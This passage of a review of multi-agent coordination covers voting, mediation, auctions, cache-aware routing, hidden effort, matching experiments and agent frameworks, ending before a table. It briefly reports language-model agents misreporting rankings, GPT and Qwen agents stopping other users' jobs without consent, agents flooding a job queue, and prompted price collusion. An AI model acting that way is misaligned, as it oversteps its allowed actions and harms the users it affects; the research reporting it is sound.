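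With the open prompt, the models still picked an option at least 93% of the time, usually without asking the users how to weigh their wishes. When users kept the choice of weighting for themselves, the models made a recommendation in only one of 3,600 answers. In almost all the others, they explained which option each approach would lead to and asked which one the users wanted. When both users had the same favourite, the models still recommended an option in 83% to 100% of cases, so they had not simply become unhelpful.

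Du's problems have only two users and explicit ratings, so they are simpler than most real ones. But an easy remedy is for the departments to agree on a rule beforehand and have an ordinary program apply it to the ratings.

### Voting or mediation

Some systems use a language model as a mediator, which reads what each side wants and writes a proposal. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* discusses one such system, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues designed in 2024 to help people with different views find common ground. Unlike a voting rule, which can only choose from the options it receives, a mediator can suggest a new one, such as patching the checkout tonight and starting the rewrite next month.

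In *Fair Agents*, Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026) prefer voting as the basis for systems that serve several groups. In their design for travel recommendations, separate agents represent travellers, businesses and third parties such as local residents. Each agent ranks possible destinations without seeing the others' preferences, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Forster and colleagues argue that voting makes each group's influence traceable, whereas negotiation between agents is resource-intensive, can settle on a wrong answer, and can favour whichever agent speaks first or argues best. They have not yet tested the design.

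There is little direct evidence on which approach is better. Forster and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Uchoa and colleagues, in which mediation could favour marginalised groups, while combining numerical preferences tended to raise the total benefit. But the comparison tested only one way of combining preferences. A rule that picks the option with the highest minimum also protects whoever is worst off, so the difference may come from the choice of rule rather than mediation itself. In another study that Forster and colleagues cite, travel agents negotiated and a vote settled the result. The way the system combined their proposals strongly affected how stable the results were and how often the system made things up.

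The two approaches can also work together. A mediator could add compromises to the list, and the departments' agents could then vote on all the options under a rule fixed in advance. The shop should avoid Borda's rule here, because a mediator could change the winner by adding an option that nobody wants, just as adding green changed the winner from blue to red. In pairwise voting, a new option can displace a Condorcet winner only if at least half the agents like it as much as the current winner or better.

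## Trade between agents of different owners

The departments that vote on the checkout all belong to one shop, which can impose a rule on them, but an outside firm can turn the shop down and rent its coder to somebody else. The shop also doesn't know the firm's costs, and after hiring the firm, it can't see how much effort the firm's agent puts in.

### One buyer and one seller

Suppose a shop wants a repair and only one firm can do it, so no rival bids set the price. The repair is worth *v* to the shop and costs the firm *c*. Only the shop knows *v*, and only the firm knows *c*. The two values are independent, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The repair is worth doing whenever *v* exceeds *c*, which happens half the time. If every worthwhile repair is done, the gain averages 1/6 over all meetings, including those where the repair isn't worth doing.

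In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism can achieve this if participation is voluntary, both sides report honestly and no outsider adds money. The theorem holds even if honesty only has to be the best reply to an honest partner. The example shows why:

1. If every worthwhile trade takes place, a shop with value *v* gets the repair with probability *v*, because that is the chance that the firm's cost is lower.
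2. A shop with a slightly higher value could report *v* and get the same deals at the same prices, each worth slightly more to it. To keep that shop honest, the mechanism must let expected profit rise with *v* at the rate *v*. The profit is then at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6.
3. By the same argument, the firm's profit must also average at least 1/6.
4. The two sides therefore need 1/3 between them, but their trades create only 1/6.

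VCG fills the gap with outside money. The shop pays *c*, the firm receives *v*, and somebody else has to supply the difference.

Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades will not happen. In a simple double auction, the shop submits a bid and the firm an asking price, and they trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. The shop has a reason to bid less than the repair is worth to it, and the firm has a reason to ask for more than its cost. In one equilibrium, the shop bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the firm asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4, where *v* is the repair's value to the shop and *c* is its cost to the firm. If the repair is worth 0.8 and costs 0.5, the shop bids 0.617, the firm asks for 0.583, and they trade at 0.6. If the repair is worth 0.7 at the same cost, the shop bids only 0.55 and they don't trade, although the repair would have created a gain of 0.2.

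In this equilibrium they trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the possible gain, because the missed trades are the least valuable. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no mechanism without a subsidy does better in this example. A fixed price of 0.5, which either side may refuse, is truthful and achieves 75% of the possible gain.

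The theorem applies only if the two sides are unsure whether a trade is worthwhile. If every repair is worth more than $10 to the shop and costs the firm at most $6, a fixed price of $8 loses no worthwhile trades.

### Double auctions with many traders

A market with many buyers and sellers can make honest bidding each trader's best strategy and run without a subsidy, while losing little of the gains from trade. Bhatt and colleagues mention a double auction by the economist Preston McAfee that does this by dropping at most one worthwhile trade.

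Suppose three shops value a repair at $20, $14 and $9, and three firms have costs of $3, $6 and $8. All three trades are worthwhile, for a total gain of $26. The auction drops the least valuable trade, between the $9 shop and the $8 firm, and uses their reports as prices, so the other two shops pay $9 each and the other two firms receive $8 each. The total gain falls to $25, of which the auctioneer keeps $2. Nobody who trades sets their own price, so the argument for honesty in a second-price auction applies to both buyers and sellers.

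With a single shop and a single firm, the rule would drop the only trade. (McAfee's full rule keeps the last trade if the bids of traders who just missed out provide a suitable price.)

### IEMAS: a market that prices cached context

*IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies VCG to a market in which many clients send requests to many agents. It accounts for a source of extra computation specific to language models. A model that has just processed a long conversation can cache its intermediate results, so it only has to process the new text on the next turn. If the next turn goes to another agent, that agent has to process the whole conversation from the start.

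IEMAS estimates the overlap *o* between a request and an agent's cache as

*o* = *l* / *n*

where *n* is the length of the new prompt and *l* is the length of its opening part that matches the last prompt this agent handled in the same conversation. Small prediction models use the overlap, the agent's current load and other features to forecast quality, delay and cost. The value of an answer to a client is

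*v* = *δP* − (1 − *δ*)*L*

where *P* is the expected quality, *L* is the delay and *δ* sets how much the client cares about each. After the work is done, the system computes the actual cost as

*C* = *π*₁(*n* − *h*) + *π*₂*h* + *π*₃*g*

Here *n* is the number of prompt tokens, *h* is the number of those read from the cache, and *g* is the number of tokens the agent writes. The three prices are for new, cached and written tokens. Suppose these prices are $1, $0.10 and $4 per million, and an agent reads 10,000 tokens and writes 500. The answer costs 1.2 cents with an empty cache and 0.48 cents if 8,000 of the prompt tokens are in the cache.

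The system collects requests for a few milliseconds and then assigns them together to maximize total value minus cost. Each request goes to at most one agent, and no agent gets more than it can handle. This problem can be solved exactly and quickly, unlike choosing the winners of a combinatorial auction, and VCG requires an exact solution. Each client pays the agent's cost plus the loss that the client causes the others. Suppose two clients want an agent's last free slot. The first values its answer at 7, the second at 5, and each answer costs 2. The first client wins and pays 2 + (5 − 2) = 5.

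Liu and colleagues prove that clients can't gain by misreporting their values and that their payments always cover the agents' costs. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because IEMAS assumes that agents report their costs honestly. Liu and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that the system itself counts the tokens. But the count doesn't show what each token costs the firm that owns the agent, and the firm could list a higher price. It has a reason to do this, because an agent is paid exactly its stated cost, so an honest one makes no profit unless the platform shares its surplus.

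The proof also covers only one batch of requests at a time, and a series of truthful auctions need not be truthful as a whole. A client that expects a long conversation may gain by overbidding on the first turn to get a good agent, because that agent's cache makes later turns cheaper.

The tests used small Llama and Qwen models on Nvidia graphics cards. The table compares IEMAS with the best of five other routing methods on each measure. Delay is the time in milliseconds before the first token of the answer.

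| Benchmark | Cache use: IEMAS | Cache use: best rival | Cost: IEMAS | Cost: best rival | Delay: IEMAS | Delay: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversations) | 80% | 53% | 6.9 | 9.5 | 355 | 342 |
| QuAC (long contexts) | 64% | 49% | 15.9 | 15.4 | 162 | 189 |
| HotpotQA (reasoning) | 9% | 5% | 28.7 | 34.2 | 284 | 372 |

Liu and colleagues report a cost reduction of 35%, but this compares IEMAS with a method that wasn't the cheapest rival on CoQA. Against the cheapest one, the saving is 27%. On QuAC, one rival was slightly cheaper than IEMAS. The comparison also leaves out accuracy, so some of the savings could come from sending more work to smaller models. (On a combined measure of client value minus cost, IEMAS did end slightly ahead.)

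The savings are evidence for routing that takes caches into account but not for the payments, because the same assignment would save just as much without them if clients are honest. Liu and colleagues tested the incentives separately by simulating bidders that were honest, always bid too high, always bid too low or bid at random. The honest bidders earned the most over 100 rounds, but none of the bidders tried to learn a better strategy.

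### Agent Exchange and COALESCE

*Agent Exchange* (2025) proposes a broader marketplace, modelled on the automated auctions that sell advertising space while a web page loads. One part of the platform turns a person's goal into tasks, another records what agents can do, and hubs assemble teams that bid for the work. The 2025 paper presents a design, and the version listed for the ICLR 2026 conference adds an evaluation in which competitive selection led to better task outcomes than direct assignment. This result supports comparing agents before hiring one, but it doesn't show that rival owners would bid honestly.

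COALESCE, by Bhatt and colleagues, lets an agent decide whether to do a subtask itself or pay an outside agent. It compares prices, skills, delays and security risks. In simulations it cut costs by 41.8% on average, but the simulations left out the main difficulty of trading with strangers by assuming that contractors were reliable and described their skills honestly.

In a test with 240 tasks and real models, the reported saving was 20.3% when the system outsourced about one task in ten at random, and 1.9% in another run without random outsourcing. The reported saving on one task was 344% of its cost. These savings are hard to reconcile with the prices, because doing a task locally cost $0.00002 while the contractors charged between $0.80 and $2, so each outsourced task should have raised the total cost.

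### Hidden effort

A firm may promise an expensive model and quietly run a cheaper one, or cut the time its agent spends on a problem. If the shop can see only whether the patch works, it can pay for success but not for effort.

*Matching Tasks to Agents* (Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2026) studies this problem. An agent that makes an effort bears a cost *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, while one that makes no effort always fails. Effort is worthwhile if the payment for success is at least *c*/*p*, which is Fradkin and Krishnan's break-even bid when there is no penalty for failure. In the repair job, *c*/*p* is $6.67 for coder A, $4.29 for B and $2.50 for C. If the shop offers $5 for a working patch, the firms behind B and C have a reason to do the work, but A's firm doesn't.

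An agent's cost and its chance of success are both private, which usually makes the best mechanism hard to find. But the agent's incentives depend only on the ratio of cost to chance of success, so the shop can treat that ratio like a bid in a reverse auction. For each agent, the best mechanism takes the profit from hiring it and subtracts the extra profit the shop would have to leave to agents with lower ratios so that they report truthfully. The agent with the highest positive result gets the task. If it succeeds, it receives the highest ratio it could have reported and still won. The mechanism is truthful, and a computer can find it quickly.

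Suppose there is only one firm, and its coder is equally likely to be like A or like B. On a $20 repair, the shop's best offer is $6.67 for success, which is enough for either type to work. Its average profit is $10.67, compared with $11.50 if it knew the type. A firm with a B coder makes $1.67 on average because it could pass for an A. On an $8 repair, the shop's best offer is $4.29, which gives it an average profit of $1.30, compared with $1.07 if it offered $6.67. An A coder then doesn't do the work, although it would have created $1.20 of value, so private information prevents some worthwhile trades, as it does in the double auction.

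Not knowing the agents' types can greatly reduce the shop's profit. With *N* agents and *K* possible types for each, Bollini and colleagues guarantee the shop only 1/(*NK*) of the profit it would make if it knew the types. They also construct cases where it makes at most 8/(*NK*) of that profit.

With two tasks, there may be no best mechanism. In one example, each task is worth $1, and each of two agents is strong with probability 99% and weak with probability 1%.

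| Type | Task 1: cost | Task 1: success | Task 2: cost | Task 2: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | $0.25 | 100% | $1.00 | 0% |
| Weak | $0.01 | 10% | $0.20 | 10% |

The shop wants a strong agent to do task 1 for 25 cents. But a weak agent that claimed to be strong would gain 1.5 cents (10% of 25 cents, which is 2.5 cents, minus 1 cent), so the shop must let it gain at least as much by admitting that it is weak. The shop can use task 2 as the reward, because a strong agent can't do that task and so won't pretend to be weak to get it.

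Task 2 costs more than it yields, so the shop wants to assign it as rarely as possible. If an agent that admits to being weak gets the task once in 100 times, the shop must pay $17 for success to provide the 1.5 cents. If the agent gets it once in 10,000 times, the shop must pay $1,502. Each reduction raises the shop's profit slightly, but the incentive disappears at zero, so no mechanism is optimal.

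The profit from this scheme approaches 74.98 cents, compared with 74.33 cents if the shop ignores task 2, so a shop loses little by refusing to promise $1,502 for a $1 task. For a fixed number of agents, Bollini and colleagues provide an algorithm that gets as close to the limit as the shop wants.

### Matching without prices

Even when prices are fixed, both sides may care whom they work with. Suppose two coders both prefer shop 1 to shop 2, and shop 1 prefers the second coder. In deferred acceptance, both apply to shop 1, which provisionally keeps the second coder and rejects the first, who then applies to shop 2. With more participants, rejected coders keep applying down their lists, and a shop can drop an earlier applicant for one it prefers. The result is stable, meaning that no coder and shop would both prefer each other to their current partners. In matchings of this kind, the stable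 outcomes are exactly the core, so no larger group can gain by breaking away.

Hoshino and colleagues compared such procedures with free negotiation, using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents had to find partners among five others in a job market, a high-school entrance system or a nursery-school system. Each market ran 100 times in each of 30 settings. All the agents knew everyone's preferences, which makes it easier to find a profitable lie. In free negotiation they had up to 30 rounds to talk, apply and accept.

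Deferred acceptance gave a stable result at least 86% of the time in every setting. When negotiators met at random, the figure was never above 60%. When they chose whom to approach, the result was stable in nearly every trial in a few settings, but in most settings less than 70% of the time. Letting applicants choose in a random order was efficient for them in at least 99% of trials, compared with at most 46% when negotiators met at random. Albayaydh and Zhao's agents also did better under a fixed rule than in conversation.

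The next table shows how often applicants submitted their true rankings. The figures for people come from earlier experiments, and those for random order were collected with different instructions. The second procedure changes deferred acceptance to give applicants better matches, but this means they can sometimes benefit from submitting a false ranking.

| Procedure | Can lying help? | Models | People |
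|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | Yes | 87% | about 70% |
| Random order | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |

Under a procedure that makes each acceptance final at once, an applicant rejected by its first choice can find its second choice already taken. The models often misreported their rankings under this procedure, and doing so usually got them an equal or better partner. Under the efficiency-adjusted procedure, misreporting often left them worse off. Truthful reports were about four percentage points less common when the problem was described as a job market than when it was described as one of the two school systems.

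### An auction for each word

Owners may also have to share a single product. *Mechanism design for large language models* (Duetting and Zuo, 2025) considers an airline and a resort whose models write one advertisement together. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and drawing one at random. In the paper's auction, the advertisers' bids determine how much each model's probabilities count in choosing each word.

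In their example, the text so far is "Mechanism Design for". The first model gives "Large" a probability of 0.8 and "Generative" 0.2, the second is certain of "Large" and the third is certain of "Generative". With bids of 1, 2 and 2, the weighted average for "Large" is

(1 × 0.8 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 5 = 0.56

and "Generative" gets the remaining 0.44.

The payment can work like a second price. Suppose the system draws the number 0.5 in advance and writes "Large" if that word's probability is at least 0.5. The second bidder gets its word with any bid of at least 1.4, because (0.8 + 1.4)/(1 + 1.4 + 2) = 0.5, so it can bid 2 and pay 1.4. Duetting and Zuo show that, under some further assumptions, payments of this kind are possible whenever a higher bid always moves the probabilities in a direction the bidder likes.

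In a demonstration with an ordinary model, the advertisement changed gradually as the airline's share of the bids fell. It first mentioned only the airline, then both companies, and finally only the resort.

The theory covers one word at a time and assumes that bidders may bid strategically but report their probabilities honestly. Duetting and Zuo consider this realistic because a model's probabilities encode its preferences in a way that isn't obvious. But an owner can train or prompt its model to exaggerate. If the first bidder wants the mixture's probability of "Large" to be as close as possible to 0.8, it can claim to be certain of that word and raise the result from 0.56 to 0.6. Averaging votes invites the same kind of exaggeration.

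### Equal budgets for every user

All these auctions favour owners with more money. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving every user the same amount of an artificial currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, data and priority in a queue. The proposal builds on Dworkin's auction and, like the equal-budget market for processors and memory, aims for a division in which no user would prefer another's share.

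Tomašev and colleagues raise several objections themselves. A more capable agent may bid better or get more out of the same resources, and Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. People who have no agent, or don't want one to act for them, would need another form of representation. A fair division may also produce less total value than an unequal one.

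The first objection undermines this aim. Equal budgets rule out envy only if each agent buys the affordable bundle its user likes best. If a weak agent misjudges what its user needs, that user may well envy someone with the same budget and a better agent. Equal budgets also don't make honest bidding safe. No one has tested the proposal, so it is unclear how large these problems would be.

Tomašev and colleagues also worry that agents negotiating thousands of times a second could cause something like the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices suddenly collapsed and automated trading contributed to the fall. A separate currency would partly insulate the agents' trade from the rest of the economy, but it must remain exchangeable to be useful.

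### What A2A and MCP specify

Agents of different owners need a common way to exchange messages in any market. Google announced A2A (Agent2Agent) for this purpose in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation reports that the first stable version, 1.0, appeared in March 2026. An agent publishes a card that describes its abilities and how to reach it, and other agents can read the card and send that agent tasks. The protocol also tracks whether a task is in progress, waiting for more information, completed or failed.

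MCP (the Model Context Protocol) connects an agent to its tools or data. A coder might use MCP to reach the shop's test server and A2A to ask another firm's tester for help.

Neither protocol specifies which offer an agent should accept or what it should pay. In COALESCE, for example, the client chooses a contractor before it sends the first A2A message, and payment takes place outside the basic protocol. Version 1.0 of A2A added signed cards, which help a client check who issued a card, but a firm can still sign an exaggerated description. A2A also doesn't describe what a vendor's agent does internally, so a client can't use it to check whether the firm used the model it promised. The Contract Net Protocol left the same questions to the designer in 1980.

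### Crowded markets and collusion

Even with honest sellers, buyers' agents can choose badly. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market for studying agents, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents that represented restaurants. Models such as GPT-5 came close to the best possible result for customers when search was perfect, but did much worse under realistic conditions. Giving the agents more options mostly reduced customers' total benefit. With Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 1,800 to 600 when the maximum number of search results rose from 3 to 100. A market can't rely on competition if buyers' agents compare offers badly, though these are 2025 models and newer ones may handle long lists better.

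Sellers can also weaken competition by keeping prices high together. Suppose two firms can each do a repair for $3 and the shop will pay up to $8. If both always ask for $8 and each wins half the jobs, each earns $2.50 per job on average. A firm that asks for slightly less wins the next job and earns almost $5, but if its rival then starts a price war, neither earns anything afterwards. Let *d* be the chance that another job follows each one. Keeping the price high is the better choice when

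2.50 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 5

which means that *d* must be at least 1/2. Agents that trade many times a day easily meet this condition, and they need no secret agreement if each can see the other's past prices.

Language models can follow such a strategy when a prompt describes it, as Yao and colleagues' bidders did, and a firm could easily write a similar prompt for its coder. The shop can make collusion harder by inviting more firms, because with ten firms *d* would have to be at least 0.9. It can also combine many small repairs into a few large contracts, which makes each one more tempting to undercut. But ten agents from one firm count as a single seller, so the shop again needs to know who owns each agent.

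## What agent frameworks use instead, and why

Few of today's agents deal with another owner's agents. Most agents work in teams that one developer built with an agent framework, and these teams rarely use auctions, Shapley values or ranked ballots. A fixed script or a lead agent assigns the work, and the team chooses its answer by a test, a judge or a simple majority vote.

### Scripts, managers and task lists

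CrewAI's *Processes* lists two ways to run a team. In the sequential process, agents carry out tasks in the order the developer listed them, and each result becomes background for the next task. In the hierarchical process, a manager (a language model or a custom agent) allocates tasks according to the agents' capabilities, reviews the results and decides whether each task is complete. For the repair job, a sequential team would always call the planner, then one particular coder, then the tester. A manager could choose among coders A, B and C, but it would have no bids or prices to compare.

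An earlier version of CrewAI's *Understanding Processes* listed a third option, a "consensual process" that would introduce "a democratic approach to task management". CrewAI had planned this process but not built it, and by June 2026 it was no longer on the list. CrewAI's documentation gives no reason for removing it. CrewAI may have found it hard to build, or its customers may not have wanted it, so its removal is not evidence that group decisions failed.

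Other frameworks are similar. In LangGraph, the developer lays out a job as a graph that specifies which steps can follow which. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa et al., 2025) reports that Microsoft's AutoGen and OpenAI's agent tools treat agents as components that solve a task under an orchestrator, and that Google's guidance concentrates on how a single agent reasons. According to Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic now both offer built-in teams, in which a lead agent starts subagents, gives each a part of the task and combines the results.

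Even the team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had little more structure than this. Martin describes a prompt with instructions for the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and for the 999 helpers to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. Helpers claimed tasks in the shared database, which many agents could write to at once.

The earlier project on the theorem used a more elaborate list, a platform called Prove2Me. Its graph linked each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent could split a statement further, and the others could use the graph to find an unproved part to start on. The second team did not use Prove2Me and used a third as many output tokens, although it also had a newer model and 47 proved lemmas from the first project.

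A task list of this kind is a mechanism too, but it has no prices and doesn't compare agents. That hardly matters when the agents all run on the same model, because they can all do a given task about equally well.

### Votes, judges and tests

In *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, Tillmann (2025) found that most systems make group decisions through a majority vote, a judge or consensus, defined there as a solution that nobody disagrees with. This agrees with the count by Zhao and colleagues, in which nearly every system used plurality voting or let one agent decide. Almost all of the systems in Tillmann's review also stop after a fixed number of rounds.

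Tillmann thinks social choice theory could help design these decisions, but takes Arrow's theorem to imply that no optimal method exists. This treats the agents' answers as preferences, but in debates about exam questions or mathematics they are judgements, for which a weighted majority can be the best rule. Arrow's theorem matters when preferences conflict, and debate systems are not meant to resolve such conflicts.

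Many teams don't need a vote, because a program can check the work. In the Fermat project, agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, and an automatic grader checked each submission. Where no such check exists, a judge often decides instead. When Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in open-source software, the agents reviewed one another's findings, but a separate arbiter agent decided which ones were valid and new.

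### The complaint about forgotten research

La Malfa and colleagues argue that companies build their frameworks on machine-learning research alone and take little notice of decades of work on multi-agent systems. They fear that developers will waste time on problems that older research has solved. In one of their examples, one agent produces data at irregular intervals and another processes it, so new data can arrive before the second agent has finished with the last batch. Standard solutions are to store the data or tell the sender to wait. Most language-model teams avoid the problem by having agents work strictly in turn or in parallel.

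The paper, which appeared at the AI conference NeurIPS, supports its case with three surveys of the literature:

- La Malfa and colleagues classified the environments in about 110 papers on benchmarks and evaluation. Most were discrete and deterministic, and nearly all presented the environment to the agents as text.
- They looked for work in which agents act independently in time and found 22 examples. For comparison, one public list of papers on language-model teams has more than 1,400 entries.
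- They read more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the group that its members don't show alone. Only a few defined a way to measure it.

None of these surveys covers auctions, voting or the division of credit. The statement about company frameworks is based on documents from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI rather than on a count. The builders probably do rarely cite the older field, but this doesn't show that their products would work better if they did.

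La Malfa and colleagues also record the opposing view that simple orchestrators and workflows designed by people are enough to coordinate even complex teams. They note that influential work from industry advises against overly complex frameworks. The builders themselves thus give simplicity as a reason, while the other explanations come from critics or have to be inferred from how the systems work.

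Bădică and colleagues repeat the complaint and cite La Malfa and colleagues for it, so they add no new evidence. Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025) do mention economics. They write in *Fetch.ai* that current frameworks lack the auctions and markets that earlier researchers studied, and rely instead on simple orchestration or basic voting. Michael Wooldridge and Emanuele La Malfa also co-wrote the La Malfa paper, so *Fetch.ai* is not independent support for it. The other three authors of *Fetch.ai* work for the company of that name, and the paper proposes the company's own platform as the remedy.

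On that platform, agents pay a fee in Fetch.ai's digital token to appear in a public register, and they can also pay one another in it. The fee would be useful in a combinatorial auction because it makes registering many false names expensive. But the token doesn't determine who gets a task or at what price. These critics of central control also offer an orchestrator, since the platform's top layer is a language model that coordinates the other agents.

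They give a more informative account of why earlier agent software failed to spread. People couldn't explain their wishes to a program in enough detail. For example, a user would have had to tell a travel program that a nine-hour stopover in Moscow is a bad way to save £10 on a trip from London to Delhi. Programs also handled ordinary language badly, and computers were too weak. Language models have largely removed these three obstacles. The fourth obstacle was that many agent platforms were academic tools that didn't fit the way programmers work, so programmers ignored them.

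This last obstacle could easily keep auctions out of today's frameworks. In CrewAI, a developer can put a manager in charge by changing two settings. To run an auction instead, the developer would have to write the bidding instructions, choose a scoring rule and find a way to correct overconfident bids.

### Agents with one owner

Auction theory devotes much of its effort to making participants honest, and a single owner's agents have little reason to lie. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied this situation in their theory of teams, which they set out in a book in 1972. The members of a team all want the same result but know different things. Member *i* observes *y*ᵢ and follows a rule *a*ᵢ that turns the observation into an action. The designer chooses the rules that maximise

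E[*u*(*a*₁(*y*₁), …, *a*ₙ(*y*ₙ), *s*)]

where *u* is the team's common payoff, *s* is the true state of the world and E stands for the average over everything that might be the case. The theory needs no payments. It asks instead which information is worth passing on, and a message is worth sending if it raises the best possible average payoff by more than the message costs.

Suppose half of the shop's faults are easy and half are hard. Coder A costs $6 and can repair both kinds, while coder C costs $1 and can repair only the easy ones. A repair is worth $20 and there is time for one attempt. A planner that can't tell the faults apart should always use A, for a gain of $14. If C tells the planner which kind each fault is, the planner sends easy faults to C for a gain of $19 and hard ones to A for a gain of $14. The average gain is then $16.50, so C's answer is worth $2.50 per fault.

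If C is honest but its answer is right only 80% of the time, a fault that it calls easy yields 0.8 × 20 − 1 = $15 when C attempts it, and the average gain is $14.50. The answer is then worth only 50 cents. At 75% accuracy it is worth nothing, because the planner does just as well by always using A.

A single owner therefore removes the conflict of interest, but someone still has to find out which agents are competent. The models that Fradkin and Krishnan tested had no reason to deceive anyone, and their estimates were still far off. Single ownership explains why agent frameworks lack payments better than it explains why they lack bids, since a planner could still learn something from each agent's stated confidence if it corrected for past results.

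### When each user has an agent

If single ownership fully explained the advantage of orchestrators, they should lose it once agents serve different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in four simulated settings. In one, researchers shared a nightly token budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers had to get their changes tested and merged before a release. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. Either one coordinator served all the users, or each user had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages. For the first two settings, the table shows results as a share of the best possible result. For the clinic, it shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic found a new one for the patient who had to make way.

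| Setting | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, the coordinator met a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

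Separate agents did badly partly because many of them did nothing. With the token budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Those that did act often failed to put the most valuable work first. In the release queue, they merged the more valuable of two changes first in 19% to 49% of cases, compared with at least 97% for the coordinator. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had a higher total value, but the users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk were worse off.

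Adding a lead with no jobs of its own improved the token budget results at every group size. When Paliskara and colleagues told the lead to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than the coordinator. In the release queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead when they knew the release manager's order of priority. In the clinic, three extra instructions, such as not to fob off an urgent patient with a waiting list, raised Opus 5's result from 71% to 95%.

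Orchestrators can therefore be useful to several owners as well. But the experiment left out the problem auctions are meant to solve. The researchers wrote each user's request in advance, including the deadline and the consequences of missing it, so no user could exaggerate. If a lead ranks jobs by their stated importance, every user has a reason to call a job urgent, just as Google's engineering teams had reasons to inflate their requests for machines. Paliskara and colleagues compared central control with free conversation and did not test a rule with payments.

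### Posted prices and flexible supply

An auction is most useful when supply is fixed and nobody knows what the goods are worth to others. Developers usually buy model calls at a posted price per token and can buy more when they need them. One agent's calls therefore don't reduce the supply for another, so each task only has to be worth its own cost.

When the supply of computing resources is flexible, developers can add more instead of rationing them, as happened in the Fermat project. In trials with 100 agents on a single machine, more than half of the runs ran out of memory, disk space or processor time and had to stop or restart. Martin and the other researchers then gave every agent its own virtual machine.

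Sometimes a developer can't buy more, because of a rate limit or a spending cap, for example. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They started programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A fixed share for each agent would have discouraged this, and so would a small charge per request if the agents had cared about it. Flexible supply is therefore a weak explanation for teams that share a fixed quota, though it is a strong one for teams that buy what they need. In 2005, Shneidman and colleagues made the related argument that earlier computing markets failed because most shared computers had cooperative users and a single controller.

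### The cost of bids

An agent has to read a task before it can bid on it. If five agents on Claude Fable 5.2 each read 20,000 tokens and write a 500-token bid, each bid costs 18 cents at the list price, 16 for reading and 2 for writing. The total of 90 cents is 15% of the price of an attempt by coder A, but almost as much as coder C charges for an attempt. The team also has to wait for the slowest bidder, unless it sets a deadline.

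Giving several agents the same background is expensive in practice. In Vals AI's tests, teams of agents built complete web applications, and most of their extra cost came from rereading stored text. Each subagent kept its own copy of the specification and its working notes, and resent both to the model with every call. At the highest effort setting, the subagents in a team running Claude Opus 5.5 read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for a single agent.

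Bidding is therefore hard to justify for small subtasks, which make up much of an orchestrator's work, but it can be worthwhile for longer tasks. SALE's agents wrote a short plan for every task, and the system still lowered the average price per token by about a third.

### Bidders without firm values

A bid should express what a task costs or is worth to the bidder, but a language model may have no stable figure to report. The same model can give different answers when someone rewords the question or asks it again, as happened in experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Du. When one owner runs the whole team of agents, only the owner gains or loses, so an agent's "value" for a test server or a turn to speak is an estimate of how much it would help the owner.

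But unstable answers cause problems for orchestrators too. A manager that picks a coder by impression also relies on a language model's estimate, and nobody can inspect that estimate because the manager never states it. A program could compute the bids from past results, as in the market of Gemp and colleagues. Instability is therefore a reason to avoid asking agents directly for their valuations, not to avoid auctions altogether.

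A bigger obstacle is that many teams consist of copies of one model. When Anthropic started 30 such agents at the same moment on a shared programming project, 18 gave their first branch of the code the same name. Agents this similar will tend to submit similar bids, so picking the best bid gains little. Agora worked best with agents that had different strengths. Copies differ usefully in what each has already read, and a planner can often find that in its own log.

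This may change as developers begin to train agents for teamwork. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes many current arrangements as "based on fancy prompts" and unlikely to last. La Malfa and colleagues want developers to train models from the start to cooperate and compete. An agent trained in many auctions or negotiations might well bid more reliably.

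### Central and decentralised coordination

Wooldridge and colleagues object to central control but concede that it makes a system easier to develop and debug. If a faulty patch reaches customers, the shop can look up which agent the orchestrator chose and what instructions it gave. If the agents arranged the work among themselves, somebody has to reconstruct the decision from their messages. But a central coordinator can become overloaded as the team grows, and if it fails, the whole team stops.

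Kim and colleagues compared the two arrangements. In their centralised teams, an orchestrator set the subtasks and combined the answers. In their decentralised teams, every agent could message every other, and the agents debated in rounds until they reached consensus. The table shows average success rates for nine models from 2025 (eight for the software repairs).

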